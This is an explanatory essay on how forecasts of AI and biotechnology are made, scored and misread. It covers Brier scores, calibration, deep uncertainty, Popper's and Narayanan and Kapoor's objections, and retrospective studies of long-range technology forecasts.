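# Forecasting artificial intelligence and biotechnology under deep uncertainty: why forecasts of transformative technology mislead

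## What a technology forecast is and how it is judged

A technology forecast is a prediction of what a machine or technique will be able to do, when, and how widely people will adopt it. In 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and AI did so in less than two years.

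*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced Simon's claim to the original talk. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the researchers' predicted date with what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven.

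The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) judges a forecast by whether people made better decisions with it than they would have made without it, and rejects accuracy as the measure. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without the forecast. Accuracy is easier to check, provided the forecast is definite.

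### Forecasts, scenarios, projections and timelines

A forecast is a statement about the future that is definite enough to check against events. Simon's chess claim is a forecast. So would be "the US drug regulator will approve a therapy based on CRISPR gene editing before 2024", which would have come true in December 2023, when the regulator approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease.

A scenario describes a possible future that its writers offer for planning, not as the expected outcome. Climate scientists have long had to make this distinction, and *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), requires only that a scenario be coherent and plausible. A well-known example in biotechnology is Event 201, an October 2019 exercise in which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners worked through a fictional coronavirus pandemic.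 In AI, *AI 2027* tells a story of very fast progress towards machines that outdo people at most things. It is close to a forecast, since Todd describes it as its writers' modal forecast, meaning the single course of events they thought most likely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also notes that some studies use "scenario" for a best guess, so readers can't tell from the label alone which meaning the writers intended.

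A projection is the result of running a model or extending a measured trend under stated assumptions. Event 201 included a projection of 65 million deaths, which came from a model of its invented virus. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a trend of improving scores and projected that AI systems would match top human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It attached the condition "if this trend continues". Under the IPCC's definition, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it the most likely outcome, and people can easily do this by accident when they leave out the condition.

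A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a stated level. In 1990, for example, the founders of the Human Genome Project planned to finish the human sequence by 2005. The 2054 date for mathematics is also a timeline, but it combines many people's answers and comes from a series of surveys. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains how these surveys work. Each respondent gives three pairs of year and probability for a milestone, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement. The year newspapers report is usually the one in which the combined curve crosses 50%.

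### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who says "rain, 90%" is not simply wrong when the day stays dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a penalty for such cases while working at the US Weather Bureau. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference from the stated probability, and square it. Someone who gives 0.9 to an event that happens pays (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Someone who gives 0.9 to an event that does not happen pays (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average of these penalties over all the questions. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and answering 0.5 to everything earns 0.25. (Brier himself added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures come out twice as large as modern ones.)

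Squaring the difference encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". If the penalty were the plain difference, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

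Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter periods from drier ones but gave probabilities that were too high. Good calibration is not enough, however. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score, on which lower is better, reflects this difference. On ten sample forecasts in Brier's paper, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21 in modern units, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

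NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns that scores on different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because part of each score reflects how variable the events were rather than the forecaster's skill. The foundation Open Philanthropy met a version of this problem when it looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that world population will exceed five billion in ten years' time. Comparison with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the past trend, would show that these predictions take little skill, but the old studies rarely had one. Calibration is also hard to check, because doing so takes many settled questions and a particular invention arrives only once.

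### Who forecasts, on what question, against what comparison

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an event has happened. Whether a forecast was accurate can depend on them, as the Human Genome Project shows. The 1990 plan set 2005 as the completion date. The project's leaders announced completion in 2003 with about 8% of the genome still missing, and a later consortium published the first gap-free sequence in 2022. The planned date was therefore two years too late if "finished" meant the 2003 sequence, or seventeen years too early if it meant a sequence without gaps.

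The mathematics forecasts raise the same issue. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI systems would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge's work with Claude plainly meets that wording. People could argue for years about whether the Riemann proof would satisfy a question that required an AI to work alone, and a question that required the Clay institute to award the prize would still be open. The panel's forecast seems far bolder than a median of 2054, probably partly because its wording is looser, although the two groups of experts also differed and answered about a year apart.

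Superforecasters are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Open Philanthropy notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, looked only one to six months ahead. Their record shows skill, but it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast technology ten years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the other participants did.

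Superforecasters habitually start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. To judge whether a new drug designed with AI will reach patients, a forecaster might start from all drugs that enter human trials, of which roughly one in ten wins approval. Another forecaster might treat AI-designed drugs as a separate class, with a short record and perhaps better odds. Much disagreement about new technology stems from the choice of reference class, and the data cannot settle that choice while the new class has so few cases. The National Research Council's committee describes a partial remedy in which at least five experts each list as many analogies as they can and rate how similar each is to the case at hand. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand.

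Many recent AI forecasts concern large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of test tasks. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hard mathematical problems with known answers. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, instead keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet. For an early round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in the sample. The square roots of these scores give typical misses of about 28 and 32 percentage points.

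### Four ways in which a forecast misleads

A forecast can be false, more confident than the evidence justifies, or too vague to be wrong. People can also mistake a true forecast for a claim about something else. These problems need different remedies, and a single forecast can have more than one of them.

Simon's chess forecast named an event and a date, and it was false because the event had not happened by then. When a definite forecast fails in this way, others can at least learn from the record.

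Overconfidence is harder to see, because judging it requires comparing a forecast with the evidence behind it, and a lucky outcome can hide it. In 1959, according to Muehlhauser, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. Good called this a guess, but a range of about 13 to 30 years was still much too narrow for a machine that nobody knew how to build. Leaving out the range altogether is worse. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

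As an example of a vague forecast, Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This could mean one universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several pathogens, or wide delivery of several vaccines, and whether the forecast came true depends on which was meant. The AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 estimate that the field would reach its goal in "five to 500 years" was instead too wide to check. It may well have honestly reflected how little he knew, since he thought that conceptual breakthroughs had to come first, but nobody who heard it could live to see it fail. He could have expressed the same uncertainty in a checkable form by giving, for instance, a 10% chance by 2000 and a 50% chance by 2100. When people cannot defend even rough odds like these, they face what planners call deep uncertainty.

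Within months of the pandemic exercise Event 201, a real coronavirus spread from Wuhan, and people asked whether the exercise had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had not, and that the exercise's 65 million deaths came from inputs unlike the real virus. Simon has also been misread. Writers still quote his 1960 claim that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser restored the surrounding passage, in which Simon expected people to keep their advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. Simon was separating what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do, but later readers failed to distinguish capability, use and effect. Even so, his literal claim about capability was false in 1980.

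A current example is the debate over whether AI systems can forecast as well as people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but noted that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions were of the kind "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", which a sports database can help answer. Other evidence supports rough equality on questions of this general kind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI entrants by a margin far too small to separate from chance. These results do not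 show that AI systems can predict when the next technological revolution will come. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI systems already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but treats it as unknown how far the skill carries over to other kinds.

### Three hard cases

If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the penalty is 0.81, but the forecast is not false, since one in ten such events ought to happen. The outcome does shift credit between forecasters. Relative to the first forecaster, a rival who said 50% now deserves five times as much weight as before. Todd was in nearly this position, having given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by December 2027. Rather than blaming bad luck, he called the estimate "woefully off" and named two errors in his reasoning. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so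 fast, and he had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. By his account, the forecast was too confident that the event would not happen.

The usual advice for judging 10% forecasts is to collect many of them and count how many of the predicted events happened. This test is less informative for AI because the outcomes are linked. One surprise, such as faster progress across the board, can cause ten events that were each given a 10% chance to all happen.

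A forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. A forecaster in 1990 might have predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1997 because computers would by then reason as people do. That forecast would have earned a perfect score even though the reason behind it was false. The false reason would do harm later, if this success encouraged the forecaster to predict that machines would soon run an office. Scoring several forecasts that rest on the same reason can reveal such an error, which a single score cannot do.

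The last case is a forecast that gets the direction right but the date wrong by twenty years. Its defenders often reply that the technology did come in the end, which replaces a definite forecast with one too vague to be wrong. How much the error matters depends on the decision at stake. A student choosing a field may not mind a delay of twenty years, while a funder who has paid for ten years of work will. Scoring can distinguish between forecasters who all got the direction right. Suppose a technology arrives thirty years after two people forecast it. The first gave 90% for arrival within ten years, 95% within twenty and 99% within forty, and receives an average penalty of 0.57 over the three questions. The second gave 20%, 50% and 90%, and receives an average penalty of 0.10.

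## Deep uncertainty: when the odds themselves are unknown

Scoring works only when a forecaster can give a probability for an event and some reason for it. Under deep uncertainty, people have no agreed grounds for such a probability. Many planners use the definition from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). By this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the main forces interact, how likely the different values in that model are, and how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

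AI meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that help with AI research will greatly speed up progress or run into bottlenecks elsewhere. They also disagree about how likely today's methods are to reach human-level ability. And people differ over how many lost jobs a society should accept in exchange for faster medical progress. This last dispute counts as deep uncertainty even among people who agree on all the facts, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "uncertainty."

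### From Knight's "risk" to levels of uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight described the idea about eighty years before this definition appeared. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A champagne maker loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as a cost, like wages. An insurer does the same with house fires by pooling many houses. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging a factory can't do this, because the decision is too unlike any other to be pooled.

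Knight described three ways to arrive at a probability. People can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. They can work out the chance of a fire by counting how many buildings burn in a year. Where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", they can only estimate. But Knight thought that these cases shade into one another, and that people probably never lack a basis of comparison altogether. He also observed that business people put a number on their own confidence anyway, and that for a single isolated decision they act the same whether the number came from counting or from judgement.

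Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know". Since people still have to act, Keynes thought they fall back on the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, that current prices and opinions are sound, and that the majority knows best. He expected opinions with so little basis to change suddenly and violently.

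In two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). ChatGPT came out between the surveys, so the shift may have been a reasonable response to news.

Later writers replaced Knight's two categories with a scale. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) put four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, and divided the fourth in two.

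| Level | What people know about the future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough for a short-term decision | Tomorrow's post |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | The choice of a supermarket queue |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | An umbrella kept in the car in case of rain |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and rival models, without probabilities | The effects of climate change on one region |
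| 4b | Only that they do not know | An event that nothing in the past pointed to |

Only Level 4 counts as deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues apply the scale separately to outside forces, how the system works, its outcomes and the weight people give to those outcomes, so one problem can be at several levels at once. The line between "a few" futures and "many" is imprecise, but putting a problem at too low a level can be expensive. Most forecasts of Channel Tunnel passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still carried less traffic than its planners had expected.

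### Risk, rarity and disagreement

An event can be very improbable without being deeply uncertain. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Conversely, a person may think human-level AI will probably arrive this century and still have no defensible odds for any particular decade.

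The definition of deep uncertainty mentions disagreement, but disagreement should count only when informed people share no method that would settle the question before they have to decide. Otherwise, one stubborn participant could make any question deeply uncertain by refusing to agree. Two gamblers who disagree about a die can settle the matter by throwing it a few hundred times. Scientists have largely settled whether the climate is changing, though some people still dispute it, but the size and local effects of the change remain open. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, AI experts and superforecasters argued for months about whether AI would cause human extinction. Few changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. That looks more like deep uncertainty than an ordinary difference of opinion.

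### Four cases

A fair die is the simplest case of risk, since everyone agrees on the odds and only the outcome is unknown. Anyone who suspects that the die is loaded can test it with more throws.

A phase 3 drug trial, the last large test before a company applies for approval, is mostly a matter of risk too. Historically, somewhat more than half of the drugs that entered this phase went on to an application, and forecasters can adjust that figure for the disease and for earlier results. The trial's designers also enrol enough patients to give the trial a known chance, often 80% or 90%, of showing that the drug works if it is as effective as they hope. The odds are less firm when a treatment is the first of its kind. No CRISPR drug had been approved before the sickle cell therapy Casgevy, so forecasters had no earlier approvals to count. But doctors knew that fetal haemoglobin, which the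 therapy switches back on, protects patients, so biological theory partly made up for the missing cases.

The arrival of human-level AI belongs at Level 4a. Different models of progress and different descriptions of the goal give very different dates. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the gap may reflect the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasters do have some evidence, since they can measure spending and computing power, which Sarma and colleagues rate as much more reliable signals than any predicted year.

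Forecasting an engineered pandemic involves different levels of uncertainty. Natural pandemics have a short record. Influenza caused four in the century before 2019 (in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), or about a 4% chance per year. No engineered pandemic has been confirmed, and the likelihood of one depends on people who hide their intentions and may change their plans when governments improve their defences. Even after a pandemic, the forecast might remain unsettled because investigators may not agree on where the virus came from. Planners can know much more about the consequences than about the odds, because hospitals can estimate much of what they would need in any severe respiratory pandemic, whatever its origin.

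### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper (not the Popper of the RAND study) argued that forecasts of history face a limit that no amount of data can remove. He set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which he directed against Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of historical development. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
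2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on that growth.

Almost everyone accepts that knowledge influences history, but it influences some things more than others. Demographers can say roughly how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 2050, because those people have already been born. Firms know how long it takes to build a power station. New knowledge could change either figure, but usually does so slowly. The premise is hard to reject for AI and biotechnology, because what these technologies can do depends largely on what people learn.

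The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is more open to challenge. Popper's reason was that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He added that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. By describing the wheel, the speaker has invented it, so its invention is no longer a future event to predict.

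MacIntyre's example depends on the wheel being unusual, in that a craftsman can build one from little more than a good description. For most modern technology, the hard part is getting from a description to a working device. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, and plenty of people have described fusion power stations. A forecaster can also predict what a technology will do without specifying its design. Someone in the Stone Age with no idea of a wheel could have predicted that people would find a way to move heavier loads.

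This suggests a general reply to Popper, which is that people can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing how. Anyone can predict, without knowing the product, that a calculator will multiply two long numbers within a second. The founders of the Human Genome Project were in a fairly similar position in 1990. They did not know the sequence, but they knew how to read DNA and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. They expected to finish in 2005, which was close to the announced completion in 2003.

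The reply is weaker for problems that have no known route to a solution. In 1957 Herbert Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but his date was thirty years too early. At any time after Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians could reasonably have guessed that someone would settle it one day, but that guess would not have helped them predict when. To forecast a date, people need either a known route whose stages they can time or many similar problems whose solution times they can measure.

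Even a correct forecast that a problem will be solved can miss what matters most, because the consequences often depend on how it is solved. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion by a method that left it unable to do anything else. Some discoveries also answer no problem that anyone had posed. A forecaster in 1990 could have predicted that doctors would one day repair faulty genes, but would have had no reason to list CRISPR gene editing, which grew out of research on odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, among the coming tools.

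Popper's argument rules out a complete forecast of any future in which people learn new things. It also gives forecasters a reason to reserve some probability for outcomes missing from their list. It does not rule out assigning probabilities to events people can already describe, and Popper accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, including the predictions economists use to test their theories.

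### Should probabilities for unprecedented events guide policy?

Even if people can describe an event in advance, they may have no good way to say how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, press this objection against estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who doubt it.
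2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, to a reliable theory or to a proven record of judgement.
3. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have none of these.
4. Therefore governments should not rest such policies on these probabilities.

The demand for justification is a principle about legitimate government, and it is awkward to apply to dangers. A government that leaves AI unrestricted also exposes people to possible harm, and some of them will not have accepted its reasons for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This is a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, so it seems to need the same justification.

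The three kinds of support might also justify an estimate together, even if none is sufficient alone. The asteroid estimate combines counts of small impacts with physical theory. Weak analogies, a rough theory and a decent forecasting record might together narrow the range for AI if their errors are independent. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt that they narrow it much. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation.

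Whether any cases are comparable to human extinction caused by AI depends on how similar they must be. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent but belonged to several wider classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They reply that the classes available for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are almost no help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. They also think theory cannot make up for the lack of comparable cases, because models that derive a date from the computing power of the human brain rest on shaky assumptions and do not address loss of control at all.

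Knight noticed that people judge an estimate by how often the same person has been right before in a more or less defined field. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot reveal exaggerated estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which forecaster was better.

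This figure is too high because it is based on two forecasters answering different questions, so luck hides the tiny difference in their skill. When both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 forecasts are enough, about 800 of them on events with a true chance below 1%. Gross errors are even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5%. The harder problem is finding hundreds of settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong on that point.

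They call their objection empirical and do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. They do not object to forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects, for which forecasters can build a record. Those forecasts can also fail badly, as Benjamin Todd's 7% forecast for a famous mathematical problem did, but forecasters can learn from such failures. The argument shows that a bare probability of extinction from AI should carry little weight in a costly public decision, but not that the danger is small or that governments should ignore it.

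### Do such probabilities mean anything?

The economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King go further in *Radical Uncertainty*. They hold that for many events people understand the causes too poorly for any probability to exist. Covid-19 is one of their examples. They write that people knew pandemics were likely, but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. In their view, attaching subjective probabilities to all possible events produces "spurious precision".

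The Covid example is weaker than it looks because it describes the event so narrowly. Before 2019 a health ministry could have used the figure of about 4% a year for a new pandemic somewhere in the world, without needing separate odds for Wuhan. A review of the book in Law & Liberty makes the stronger point that it makes no sense to assign a probability to something nobody has yet imagined. A forecaster can still assign 10% to "something not on this list", but a planner can learn almost nothing from that number about what to prepare for.

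Subjectivists answer that a probability is a degree of belief, which a person reveals by choosing between bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage developed this view. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if human-level AI arrives by 2040, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. The buyer spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. To avoid such sure losses, people must hold beliefs that obey the laws of probability, whether the event is common or unique. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on such grounds in 1976, in a passage Kay quotes in *Radical uncertainty*, an article that preceded the book. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) add that policy decisions rest on beliefs about unique events, such as whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement.

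The betting argument shows only that beliefs should be consistent with one another. Someone who gives human extinction from AI a chance of one in a million can be as consistent as someone who gives it one in two. The argument also assumes that people will name a single price at which they would take either side of a bet. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg showed why many will not. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, people tend to prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they keep that preference when the prize is for black. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain both choices. Savage's followers call this pattern a mistake, while others think it is a sensible response to missing information.

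A probability for an unprecedented event is meaningful, because it describes how a person would bet, but it may not be reliable. Two forecasts of 50% can differ greatly in reliability. Ten more tosses of an ordinary coin would hardly change anyone's estimate of its chance of heads, whereas one striking laboratory result might move a forecast about AI from 50% to 80%. A policymaker who hears only "50%" cannot tell these situations apart, so forecasters should also say what evidence would change the number and by how much.

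When outcomes are known, researchers can measure how accurate subjective probabilities are. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially inclined to think that false statements were true, but the bias appeared to be correctable. These results challenge both camps. Researchers could score and improve the judgements, which suggests that the numbers contained real information, but anyone who had relied on the officials' stated confidence would have been misled.

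### The objections in 2026, and the case for doing both

Sarma and colleagues restate these doubts for artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) They point out that nobody has a record of forecasting this event, which had not happened when they wrote, and that skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to it. Unlike a prediction about a die roll, a forecast about AI can also change the outcome. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip makers planned around. A forecast that AI will arrive soon may attract money that speeds it up or rules that slow it down. Any probability of disaster therefore depends on what people do after hearing it, and a forecast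 that leaves out its assumptions about policy is hard to interpret.

Their review also raises a more basic objection, that there may be no single event to forecast. AI systems can be expert at writing code and poor at simple physical reasoning, so the date of "human-level" AI depends on which abilities count. Williams reported that, after the review appeared, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude, but even a system that can help with such a proof does not meet a definition that requires it to do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that researchers may not yet agree on what would count as evidence, in which case more data alone will not end the dispute. They recommend forecasting several abilities separately and using forecasts of general intelligence mainly to choose which futures to prepare for. This is a sensible use of weak forecasts, although somebody still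 has to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for.

Nassim Taleb, who popularized the term "black swan", and his co-authors criticize forecasting tournaments for a different reason. Most tournament questions have yes-or-no answers, but the harm from pandemics or wars depends heavily on their size. If two diseases each had a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, a forecaster would give the same answer for both. But if one could kill at most two million and the other up to a hundred million, a health ministry should prepare for them very differently. Asking about several death tolls would help, but the highest are so rare that hardly any forecasts about them could be scored meaningfully.

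Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, not to measure such extremes. It therefore needed questions that events would settle quickly. They see this work and warnings about catastrophic surprises as complementary, and concede that nobody knows how far training can improve judgements of rare, extreme events. They also ask how Taleb's side can justify expensive precautions without judging, at least tacitly, how likely the disasters are. A government that funds vaccine factories but not defences against an alien landing has made such a judgement, even if no official wrote down a number.

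## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. The list included both the pervasive use of computers in business and human hibernation for months or years. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade all 100 forecasts. A complete list is much better evidence than anecdotes about brilliant or foolish predictions, because it includes forecasts that people have forgotten.

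Other researchers have scored sets of old forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as correct.

### What counts as right

Albright's eight experts graded the forecasts on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts passed, but no other field did better than about half. The experts disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

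It is hard to say whether 45% is a good result, since nobody asked informed people in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was. It is clearer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They listed another 25 innovations as "less likely", with odds that could be as high as five to one in favour, so they presumably gave each of the original 100 at least an 83% chance. If they had given every forecast 83%, their Brier score would have been about 0.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. They also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds it most natural to read hundreds of its statements as predictions.

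Albright's panel asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also required the date to be roughly right. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The sample was 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. These rates understate how much accuracy falls over time, because the rule allows a twenty-year forecast to miss by six years but a three-year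 forecast to miss by only eleven months. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting which events would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and UN population projections, but left another 325 unchecked for lack of time or data. Under the same 30% rule, about 35% of the checked forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten years ahead, which fits poorly with the 14% in the earlier study.

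Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time in this sample, and those based on expert opinion only 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the gap may be due more to that report than to the method. The statistical test does not support Mullins's conclusion that expert opinion, like the other methods, beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The test could only have shown that experts did worse than guessing, and its failure to show this is not evidence that they did better.

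Both studies found that predicted dates were too late about as often as they were too early, but timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. The finding therefore does not rule out the common belief that forecasters promise too much too soon. In Mullins's analysis, 187 of 423 forecasts had no date of fulfilment to compare with the prediction. Some of these concerned lasting conditions, such as where most people would live, but counting the others would shift the balance towards forecasts that were too early. Mullins had already set aside another twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years, apparently because the events came so late.

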